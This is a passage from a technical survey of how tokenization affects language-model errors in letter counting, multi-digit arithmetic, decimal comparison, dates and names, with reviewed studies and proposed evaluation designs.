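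Zheng and colleagues did find improvements on some tasks. Single-character tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 49.7% to 57.4% on inventing phrases for acronyms and from 68.6% to 82.9% on choosing the right description of a piece of code. Grouping digits from the right instead of the left nearly doubled its score on ten-digit arithmetic.

The letter-counting test is the most useful for deciding whether tokenization caused an error. All of its words were single tokens of five to ten characters, so the standard segmentation hid every letter. Splitting the words into single-character tokens raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. The model still got 26.5% of the answers wrong when each letter was its own token. Hidden letters may have caused somewhat more than a fifth of the original errors, since the measured gain is net of any errors the unfamiliar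 tokens introduced.

Splitting words into smaller tokens does not generally help models with letter tasks. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, single-character tokens lowered the scores of all three models by 5.7 to 15.3 points.

These experiments need a post-trained model. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, produced garbled output when the prompt was split into single characters. They still recognized the words, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 90.8% of them correctly. But neither it nor the instruction-tuned version could reliably tell an oddly segmented word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models imitate the apparent misspellings, while instruction-tuned models answer fluently regardless. Garbled output from a base model therefore doesn't show that it failed to understand the word.

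An older approach instead looked for text that tokenizers cut badly. In *Tokenization Matters!* (2024), Wang and colleagues used the vocabularies of open models to build sentences in which a token was likely to straddle the boundary between two words. Chinese is well suited to this because it has no spaces between words. The sentences led prominent models of the time, including GPT-4o, to give wrong answers. Such a dataset is good for finding failures, but to attribute one to segmentation, an evaluator also needs to test the same sentence with a better segmentation, because a sentence with awkward word boundaries may be hard to read however it is tokenized.

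### Correlating errors with token properties

A correlational test leaves the input unchanged. The evaluator asks the model about many words, runs the tokenizer on each, and checks whether errors correlate with properties such as the number of tokens. This avoids the problems caused by unfamiliar segmentations and works for any model with a public tokenizer.

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) did this on the largest scale. It used 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, drawn from ordinary text and spread evenly over the lengths. Seven models answered four kinds of question about the strings, giving only a number each time: how often a character occurs, how many different characters there are, the position where a character first occurs, and the position where it last occurs.

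| Model | Count a character | Count different characters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
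| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

Counting one letter, the famous kind of question, was the easiest task. Finding a letter's position was much harder, especially its last position. The models tended to undercount letters, and different models got different words wrong. Their answers for the last position tended to be too high, and most models failed on many of the same words.

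Uzan and Pinter then calculated the correlation between correctness and each property of a word. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative value here means that accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Task | Models | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Characters per token | Length of the token with the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a character | Average of seven | −0.209 | −0.307 | −0.048 | −0.136 | not measured |
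| Count a character | GPT-4o | −0.099 | −0.340 | 0.009 | −0.083 | not measured |
| Count different characters | Average of seven | −0.383 | −0.233 | −0.143 | −0.219 | not measured |
| Count different characters | GPT-4o | −0.301 | −0.099 | −0.108 | −0.183 | not measured |
| Find first position | Average of seven | −0.185 | −0.306 | 0.000 | −0.160 | −0.230 |
| Find first position | GPT-4o | −0.136 | −0.170 | 0.059 | −0.158 | −0.245 |
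| Find last position | Average of seven | −0.185 | 0.071 | −0.039 | −0.134 | −0.148 |
| Find last position | GPT-4o | −0.180 | −0.126 | 0.020 | −0.185 | −0.259 |

The number of tokens hardly matters for counting a character or finding its position. Counting accuracy falls mainly as the character occurs more often. Accuracy in finding positions correlates with the length of the token containing the character, which fits the idea that a long token makes its letters' positions harder to identify. Token length was the strongest correlate for GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, but not for the average of all seven.

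The correlations are also modest. The largest token effect for GPT-4o is −0.259, which, when squared, means token length accounts for about 7% of the variation in correctness. Part of that may be due to word length, since only a long word can contain a long token. Uzan and Pinter did not measure this property for the counting tasks, so CharBench does not rule out a similar effect there.

Mistral-7B shows how a default answer can be mistaken for counting ability. It beat the ten times larger Llama-3.3-70B at counting a character, but its accuracy fell more steeply than any other model's as the correct count rose (correlation −0.531). A tendency to give low answers would produce this pattern.

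*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* tested eight models on 10,000 words and examined how common the words and tokens are. Each model had to list every letter of a word with its count, and one wrong count was enough to mark the word as a failure. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half.

Errors correlated most strongly with repeated letters. The correlation between errors and the number of repeats (a word's total letters minus its distinct letters) was between 0.45 and 0.72, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens. Word frequency had no visible effect. The correlations for token frequency were between −0.08 and −0.15, which the researchers treat as close to zero, but they were negative in all eight models, so common tokens may reduce errors slightly. The frequencies came from a public word list because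 most developers do not publish their training data.

One comparison in this study is close to an experiment. The researchers took letters that occur exactly twice in a word and compared error rates when both were in one token, like the r's in "berry", with error rates when they were in two. The first case requires information about how many times the letter occurs in a token, and the second requires adding one and one. The error rates were similar. The models also rarely listed letters that weren't in the word, and the researchers conclude that the models have difficulty counting letters, not recognizing them.

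That conclusion is plausible but goes slightly beyond the data. Knowing that "berry" contains an r is easier than knowing that it contains two, and a model could be as bad at remembering double letters as it is at adding counts across tokens. The number of tokens is also an ambiguous measure. A word split into more tokens has more counts to add, but each token hides fewer letters, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

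The studies disagree about why models miscount common letters. The 10,000-word study found more errors on frequent letters such as e and attributed them to those letters repeating more often within a word. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in random strings of equally likely letters. With every letter in its own token, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly in 61.6% of strings of 80 to 100 letters and e in 51.9%. Neither repetition nor letters hidden inside tokens can explain that difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vectors of common letters carry more unrelated information, but they did not test this.

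### Comparing strings on either side of the vocabulary cutoff

Strings in a tokenizer's vocabulary are more common than strings outside it, so simply comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of tokenization with that of frequency. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, avoided this by comparing only strings near the cutoff, where byte-pair encoding reaches its preset vocabulary size and stops merging. The last string added to the vocabulary is about as common as the first one left out, but it is a single token, while the one left out is split in two.

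Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works like a comparison of students who scored just above and just below the mark for a scholarship. The two groups are alike in nearly everything else, so a sudden difference in their later results is probably due to the scholarship. Lesci and colleagues fitted the following equation to strings near the cutoff:

average log-probability of the string = f(rank) + ψ × W

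The rank is the string's place in the order of merges, and f is a smooth trend, here a straight line. W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the others, so ψ is the size of the jump at the cutoff. Attributing the jump to tokenization assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and those just outside had an average of −10.60. The difference is 2.88 nats (natural-log units), so having its own token made a string about 17.8 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

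An ideal model would give a string the same probability however the tokenizer split it. In the models Lesci and colleagues tested, the effect of tokenization on that probability fell sharply early in training and then slowly grew again. The effect was smaller at 340 million parameters than at 57 million but changed little between 340 million and 850 million, so it may persist in much larger models, which they did not test.

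This design has an advantage over changing the segmentation because the model receives every string in its standard form. However, it is hard to apply to existing models, because the evaluator must know which tokens would have come just after the cutoff, and developers seldom publish that list, so Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers and models.

The result shows that tokenization changes the probability a model assigns to text, but not that it causes letter errors, because nobody asked these models about letters. Giving a string its own token makes the string more probable but may hide the positions of its letters, so the two effects could even go in opposite directions. Using letter-counting accuracy as the outcome would directly test whether tokenization causes letter errors. If accuracy were lower for strings just inside the cutoff than for those just outside it, hidden letters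 would be the likely reason.

### Counting when the tokens hide nothing

The remaining design is to remove hidden letters from the task and check whether the errors disappear. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of items, which requires no knowledge of spelling. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time.

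Every model whose limit could be determined lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit and collapsed soon after it. In 77 models with an optional reasoning mode, turning the mode on did not change the median limit, although it typically used 224 times as many output tokens.

So models make counting errors even when every item is visible to them. But a counting limit of 50 cannot explain why a model miscounts three r's. In an experiment closer to letter counting, Dai and Fan mixed the target item with other items, much as r's are mixed with other letters in a word, and had six open models answer without reasoning. Accuracy was between 10% and 48%, even though the counts were far below those the same models handled in uniform sequences. As with the late suppression of letter counts, probes could often recover the count more accurately than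 the models reported it.

Reasoning also helps less with rows of identical items than with words. The letters of "marmalade" differ, so a model can write them out and keep track of where it is, but in a row of identical items nothing distinguishes one position from the next. The two models that Dai and Fan tested made mistakes even in copying such sequences beyond a few hundred items.

The design does not completely remove the effect of tokenization. One leading model counted up to 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). In an earlier version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan note that such shifts sometimes occurred with little change in the number of tokens, so sequence length alone doesn't explain them. In a test of 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77%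 of the variation in capacity, and differences between combinations accounted for 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%. An evaluator who wants to measure counting alone should therefore try several symbols and separators.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the wrong number of s's in "senselessness", which has six. Five versions of the question can help to show why. The first is the original question, with only a number as the answer. The second gives the letters separately, as "s, e, n, s, e, l, e, s, s, n, e, s, s". The third replaces each s with "sun" and every other letter with "map", and asks how many times "sun" occurs:

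sun, map, map, sun, map, map, map, sun, sun, map, map, sun, sun

The last two versions repeat the plain word and the separated letters but ask the model to go through the letters one by one and keep a running count. The table shows what to expect from a model with each problem.

| Question | Cannot see the letters | Cannot count without working it out | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word, number only | wrong | wrong | wrong |
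| Separated letters, number only | right | wrong | wrong |
| "Sun" and "map", number only | right | wrong | wrong |
| Plain word, running count | wrong | right | wrong |
| Separated letters, running count | right | right | right |

The "sun" and "map" version is a control for the separated-letter version. A model that answers it correctly but fails on the separated letters can count thirteen items, so something about the row of letters must be causing the error. The model may, for instance, be reassembling the letters into the word.

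This word contains one l, two n's, four e's and six s's, so a model that gives the same number for all four letters is giving a default answer rather than counting.

A single word can come out right or wrong by chance, so the evaluator should run all five versions on a few hundred words. Suppose that 60 of 200 plain words come out wrong, and that separating the letters corrects 25 of them but produces 10 new errors. The net improvement is 15 words, but reporting only that figure would hide the 10 errors introduced by the unusual format. Running the plain words twice shows how many answers change even when the input stays the same.

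Even with good data, there may be no single figure for tokenization's share of the errors. In Zhang and colleagues' shortest strings, accuracy rose from 30.1% for plain strings with direct answers to 96.8% for fully separated letters with a running count. Separating the letters added 20.6 points with direct answers and 51.1 points with a running count. The running count added 15.6 points on plain strings and 46.1 points on separated ones. Because each change helped more when combined with the other, an evaluator should report accuracy with neither change, with each alone, and with both.

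### The answer for each task

Tokenization is probably a minor cause of errors in counting the letters of ordinary words. Models mainly miscount repeated letters and often give default answers, and many errors remain when every letter has its own token. Tokenization matters most when the whole word is a single token, which hides the individual letters.

Tokenization is a more likely cause when a model gets a letter's position wrong. Accuracy falls as the token containing the letter gets longer, most clearly in GPT-4o. This evidence is correlational, so an evaluator should confirm the cause by retesting the model with the letters separated.

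Letter errors in random strings are the clearest cases of tokenization error, because the model cannot rely on remembered spellings and its careful running counts are correct far more often when each letter has its own token. The same may apply to serial numbers, passwords and other codes, though Zhang and colleagues tested only strings made from a few different letters.

For long rows of identical symbols, limits on counting are enough to explain the errors.

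Except for the counting-capacity test, all of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the balance may differ in current models.

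## Testing arithmetic, long numbers and dates

To count the r's in "berry", a model needs to know which letters the token contains, but to add two numbers it also needs to know the value of each token. The digits 830 represent 830 on their own, but 8,300,000 at the start of 8302080. How easily a model can work out that value depends partly on how its tokenizer groups digits.

### Digit grouping

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used byte-pair encoding for numbers as well as words, so a number such as 710 could have its own token while 711 did not (Singh and Strouse, *Tokenization counts*, 2024). Most developers have since adopted fixed rules for splitting numbers. According to *Benford's Curse* (2025), Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 give every digit its own token. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups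 of three from the left. Llama 3.1 also uses groups of up to three.

People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080, so that every group has a fixed place value. Grouping from the left loses this. The table shows both groupings for an addition from Singh and Strouse.

| | Groups from the left (no commas) | Groups from the right (commas) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830-208-0 | 8-302-080 |
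| Second number | 352-945-6 | 3-529-456 |
| Sum | 118-315-36 | 11-831-536 |

With commas, each token of the sum is the total of the matching tokens in the two numbers being added: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. The tokenizer has no tokens that combine digits and commas, so it has to start a new token at each comma.

Without commas, the first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, but the first token of the sum holds only three digits, 118. The 2 moves to the next token, where a carry from 208 + 945 = 1153 changes it to a 3. That token, 315, therefore combines digits from two columns of tokens. This happens because the sum has an extra digit, so its first token, 118, is in hundred-thousands, while 830 is in ten-thousands.

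In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) built a calculator module into Llama 3.1. The module had serious trouble extracting numbers when they lined up the digits by place value, with units under units. Lining them up from the first digit, as the tokenizer does, solved the problem.

### The comma experiment

Singh and Strouse tested whether the grouping affects accuracy. They gave 90 addition problems to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each problem used numbers with seven to nine digits and came after eight worked examples. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

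Spaces, periods, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, even though numbers are rarely written like 8#302#080. This suggests that the familiarity of commas does not explain the improvement. Separators that preserved the grouping from the left, as in 830,208,0, often lowered accuracy. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which gave the model more tokens to compute with, did not close the gap.

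A larger test with GPT-3.5 controlled the length of the answer. When the sum had more digits than either of the numbers being added, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In almost all the failures, the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first digit of the second token, like the 3 in 315 above. The number of carries made little difference.

When the sum was as long as one of the addends, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 problems. In two thirds of those problems the addends had different lengths, so their digit groups did not line up. Apparently the model could handle this misalignment, but not a sum whose digit groups lined up with neither addend.

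When GPT-3.5 first rewrote the problem with commas itself, it also did nearly as well as when the prompt already had them. Using commas only in the answer helped less. The model therefore had access to the digits but could not regroup them while computing the answer.

This is strong evidence that tokenization caused most of these errors, because the numbers stayed the same and the controls rule out the obvious alternatives. However, the models are old. The effect was weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 version and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. Zheng and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B did much better on ten-digit arithmetic when digits were grouped from the right, which suggests that the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

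### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 additions of two random numbers of that length and asked each model to write just the answer. They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a response if any number in it was the correct answer.

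Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. At 20 digits, most models already made a noticeable number of errors. The prompt asked for only the answer, which left them little room to express doubt. Their errors were confident in the sense that they showed no doubt, but the study did not measure the models' probabilities or stated confidence.

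Most of the errors fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left computes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places.

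In a close-carry error, the model carries a 1 when the digits in a column add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. For 11 + 19 = 30, an answer in the twenties is a close-carry error. The test uses only the first wrong digit from the left.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to three (inferred) | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to three | 77.5% |
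| GPT-5 | up to three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | one (inferred) | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one (inferred) | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | one | 55.6% |

When a tokenizer was not public, Bie and colleagues inferred how it groups digits from the token counts that the company's API reports. The count rose by one for every three digits added with Claude Opus 4.1, and for every digit with the Gemini models.

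Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

#### Misalignment and tokens

The pattern of misalignment errors clearly reflects tokenization. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits. A 21-digit number fills seven tokens exactly, while a 20-digit number ends with a two-digit token. As numbers got longer, the misalignment rate rose and fell every three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models that read single digits.

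The short token at the end seems to be the problem here, so this effect differs from the one in the comma experiment. When two random numbers of equal length are added, the sum has an extra digit about 60% of the time, and its digit groups then don't line up with those of the addends. This happens at every length, including multiples of three, so it could lower accuracy generally but would not make every third length easier.

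Single-digit tokens do not solve the problem. The models that use them showed no pattern repeating every three digits, but they tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model track its position in a number, and that mixing tokens of different lengths cancels part of this benefit. A 60-digit number takes 20 tokens in groups of three and 60 as single digits, so a model that uses single digits has more tokens to track. But models from different companies also differ in size and training, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than the three-digit pattern within a single model.

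*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers an explanation for errors in long calculations in which the tokenizer plays no special part. At each step, the model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, and these small errors accumulate. The paper proposes labeling each digit with its place, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. Testing these labels would not clearly show whether attention or tokenization causes the errors, because the labels sharpen the model's attention but also separate the digits and state their place values.

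#### Close carries

Close-carry errors look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues modeled them by assuming that a model fails at each close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

(1 − p)^n

With p = 2%, a model gets a sum with 4 close carries right 92% of the time and one with 15 right 74% of the time. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a 75-digit addition typically has 15. The formula often accurately predicted how many close carries a model would get right before its first error, especially for Gemma 3. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

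Tokenization may still influence where carrying errors occur. A model writes its answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so it must predict any carry from digits it has not yet written. In Singh and Strouse's comma condition, 24 of the 25 errors were off by one, and all 24 were in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. Bie and colleagues did not check whether close-carry errors also cluster there.

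### Copying errors after tool use

Letting the model run code removes most of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script to calculate the sum, and it was far more accurate than without code. It still failed when it did not use the tool or copied the tool's result incorrectly. Bie and colleagues do not report how often each happened.

A model that uses a tool for a calculation can still miscopy the result, because it has to reproduce the number token by token, and a single dropped or repeated token changes it. The error is easy to miss because the log shows that the model ran the right calculation, which may also make users trust the answer more. An evaluator can detect the error automatically by comparing the tool's output with the number in the final answer, after removing commas and spaces. The evaluator can also check the log to see whether the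 model called the tool and passed it the right numbers, since the model has to copy those as well.

### Newer models and other calculations

In August 2026, Ni published tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*. The tests use *Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Ni separated numbers of ordinary length from numbers longer than those the models were likely trained on.

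| Model | Ordinary lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Long numbers remained a problem for these models, although Gemini 3 largely overcame it with extended reasoning. The reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens per question and lowered accuracy on numbers of ordinary length. On longer numbers, it raised accuracy by 28.7 percentage points on calculations and digit operations, and by 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers and converting between formats.

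Ni attributes some differences between the models to their tokenizers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reliably compared much longer decimals than the other models did, while Gemini 3 was better at counting digits. These comparisons can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the models differ in many other ways.

Errors in addition also don't reliably predict errors in other operations. In *Close enough?* (2026), an October study of multiplication in small models, errors did not cluster around carries as they do in addition. The Qwen models often got a digit wrong but preserved whether it was odd or even. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern. Qwen and Gemma both split numbers into single digits, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain the difference. The study suggests that the models' design or training may also contribute.

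### Why models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9

The best-known error with decimals is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The usual explanation, given by Ni, is that a tokenizer may split the numbers into 9-.-11 and 9-.-9, and the model then compares the last tokens, where 11 is larger than 9. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a new way of tokenizing numbers, also attributes the error largely to tokenization.

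Models may rank 9.11 above 9.9 for reasons other than tokenization. In software version numbers and numbered document sections, 9.11 comes after 9.9, and a model that has read many of these may apply the same order to decimals. It may also have learned to treat the digits after the point as a whole number, a mistake children make too. These explanations predict different results in some tests.

| Change to the question | Tokens are the cause | Version numbers are the cause | A false rule is the cause |
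|---|---|---|---|
| Split "11" into two tokens | error disappears | error remains | error remains |
| Ask about 9.11 kg and 9.9 kg | error remains | error disappears | error remains |
| Write 9.90 instead of 9.9 | error disappears | error disappears | error disappears |

Writing 9.9 as 9.90 is a useful remedy but cannot identify the cause of the error. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) includes an example in which a reasoning model based on Qwen, unprompted, rewrote 0.9 as 0.90 to compare 8.11 with 8.9 and got the right answer.

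The most direct evidence against the tokenizer account comes from a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B compared 9.11 with 9.8 and chose 9.11 on the grounds that "11 is greater than 8". Its tokenizer has no token for 11, so the model must have combined the two digits itself. This is a single example, but it shows that the error can occur without the token that supposedly causes it.

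Llama-3.1-8B reads 11 as one token, but that alone does not determine whether it compares 9.8 and 9.11 correctly. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, used several prompt formats to ask the model which number is bigger. It was wrong every time in one format and right every time in another, although the numbers were the same.

Sandoval then copied the attention patterns from one layer of the successful run into the failing run, which corrected the answer. Copying the failing run's patterns into the successful run caused the error. The model could evidently produce either answer from the same numbers.

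Llama-3.1-8B also compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both formats. The tokenizer account most clearly predicts an error here, because the token 12 represents a larger number than the token 7. A general false rule, or a general habit of reading decimals as version numbers, would also produce an error here. The string 9.11 may have special associations, for example with the date September 11.

Sandoval's study tested each format 1,000 times, but with a setting that always selects the most probable token, so the repetitions provide little more information than one run. The main text also reports that the question-and-answer format is the one that fails, while the appendix shows it as the one that works. The study is therefore stronger evidence that format matters than that any particular format is safe.

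Two other studies suggest that number comparison has problems beyond tokenization. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Probes could extract the correct comparison from the models' internal vectors much more accurately. As with letter counts, the models encoded the information but did not use it in their answers.

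*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models confuse numbers that are close in value with numbers that look alike. A model asked for the concentration closest to 785 may choose 685, which shares two digits with it, over 791. All the models made some of these errors, and they made more with longer numbers.

Tokenization may make the 9.11 error more likely in some models, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An evaluator who finds the error should not report it as a tokenization error without further tests.

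### Dates

A date combines three numbers, and a tokenizer may split it in the middle of one of them. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 10271606, for October 27, 1606, into 102-716-06. The first token contains the month and the first digit of the day, and the second contains the second digit of the day and the first two digits of the year.

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) studied the consequences in *Date Fragments*. Their benchmark has 6,500 questions in 21 date formats, which ask models to find a fact about a given date, recognize the same date in another format, or add and subtract days. They measured how badly a tokenizer breaks up a date with a fragmentation ratio:

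F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × lost separators + 0.05 × extra tokens + 0.30 × θ

The "split" term is 1 if the tokenizer splits the day, month or year, and the next term is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. The number of extra tokens is relative to an ideal segmentation, which here is 10-27-1606. The last term, θ, is 0 if the tokens match the ideal ones and 1 if none of them do. For 102-716-06, the ratio is 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.40.

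Models were less accurate on more fragmented dates, with a correlation of −0.61 across periods and −0.42 across formats. Bhatia and colleagues associate heavy fragmentation with accuracy drops of up to ten points on uncommon dates. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 71.2% on dates written as DD/MM/YYYY and 61.2% on DDMMYYYY.

However, the comparison across periods also depends on how familiar the dates are. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy and the average fragmentation from the tokenizer it shares with GPT-4o.

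| Period | Fragmentation ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 0.32 | 61.7% |
| 2000–2009 | 0.31 | 67.9% |
| 2010–2025 | 0.22 | 70.5% |
| After 2025 | 0.30 | 58.2% |

Accuracy rose by 6.2 points between the first two periods, while fragmentation hardly changed. The model did worst on future dates, even though they were slightly less fragmented than dates before 2000. If some dates were rare in the training text, the model would show this pattern even with a perfect tokenizer.

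The ratio is also debatable because it rates single digits as worse than 102-716-06, even though a single-digit token can never mix part of a day with part of a year. Single digits score 0.55 for the same date, largely because they take more tokens.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues extended the work to five languages in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (March 2026). They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language, and wrote each in four date formats, for a total of 15,000 questions. They also revised the ratio to fit people's judgments of how serious different splits are.

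The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy in date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. In a statistical analysis of 285,000 answers, fragmentation also predicted errors in Hausa and Arabic, but had almost no effect in English, German and Chinese. In those three languages, the better predictor was how regularly a model's internal vectors arrange years in order, as measured with probes.

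The researchers conclude that tokenization is a major obstacle in languages with little training text, while in other languages, models have been trained on enough split dates to piece them back together. Gemma 3's tokenizer, for example, keeps the German month "Oktober" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into three pieces, although it splits the digits of the year the same way in both languages.

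Fragmentation does not explain why models do worse in Hausa than in English, though. For ordinary calendar dates, the study's average fragmentation scores are lower for Hausa than for English with every tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 0.12 in Hausa and 0.34 in English, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered 41.3% of the Hausa questions correctly and 66.7% of the English ones. The scarcity of Hausa training text is a more likely reason for the gap. It may also contribute to the correlation within Hausa, since unusual month names are harder to tokenize and less familiar. The study covers only two languages with little training text, and the researchers call their conclusions about such languages suggestive.

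Differences in date format help reconcile the two studies. The 2025 benchmark includes dates without separators, in which a token can contain parts of two different numbers. English dates in the multilingual benchmark use only hyphens, slashes or words, which keep the day, month and year apart. Its weak English correlation is therefore little evidence about dates like 10272031. The ten-point drop in the earlier study is still a reason for concern about such dates, though it could partly reflect how unusual the format is.

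### A short test design

A test of arithmetic should vary the length of the numbers and their grouping separately. Six consecutive lengths, such as 30 to 35 digits, include each possible remainder from division by three twice. Each addition then appears in four versions. The versions shown here use a shorter addition, 4725318 + 6148257 = 10873575, and a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left.

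| Version | First number | Digit groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4725318 | 472-531-8 |
| Commas from the right | 4,725,318 | 4-725-318 |
| Commas from the left | 472,531,8 | 472-531-8 |
| Spaces | 4 7 2 5 3 1 8 | 4-7-2-5-3-1-8 |

If grouping digits with commas from the right reduces errors and grouping them from the left does not, the way the model groups digits is a likely cause of the errors. If both help equally, the commas probably matter more than the grouping. For a model that reads each digit separately, commas do not change the groups, so any improvement must have another cause, such as the commas helping the model track each digit's position.

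With 400 additions per length and version, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The evaluator should separately report results for sums that are longer than both addends, and sort the errors into misalignment, close carries and others. If the model has tools, the evaluator should also record whether the model used them and whether it copied the result correctly.

For dates, the same day can appear in several formats:

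| Format | Digit groups | Tokens that mix day, month or year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2031 | 27, 203-1 | none |
| 2031-10-27 | 203-1, 10, 27 | none |
| 20311027 | 203-110-27 | 110 |
| 10272031 | 102-720-31 | 102 and 720 |

Using days after the 12th avoids confusion between day and month. For formats without separators, the prompt should also state the order of day, month and year. Repeating the questions with the years 1631 and 2131 shows how much accuracy depends on familiar dates. The tokenizer splits these years into groups of the same lengths as it does familiar years, so a drop in accuracy suggests a cause other than grouping.

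Testing each date takes two separate conversations. In one, the tester asks the model to write the date in words, and in the other, to give the date 45 days later. If the model misreads 10272031 but not 2031-10-27, the cause is the segmentation or the unfamiliar format. If it reads both correctly but gets the later date wrong, the error is in the calculation.

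## Testing rare names and barely trained tokens

To answer a question about a person or place, a model has to use the name to recall facts from memory, whereas the letters of "marmalade" or the digits of an addition are given in the question. A tokenizer can interfere with this recall by splitting the name into misleading pieces, or by giving a string its own token that rarely appears in the training data. The evidence that barely trained tokens cause errors is much stronger than the evidence that split names do.

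### How a model assembles a name

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n-ort-he-astern, "Hawaii" into Hawai-i, and lowercase "hawaii" into ha-w-ai-i. Models still handle such words well, so they must combine the pieces at some point.

For names, this seems to happen at the last token. A model processes text from left to right, so its vector for "Space" can't depend on whether "Needle", "Station" or "Jam" follows. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier experiments in which information about the Space Needle collected, in the early layers, in the vector of the name's last token, "le". The model retrieves the tower's city from that vector when it has to name it.

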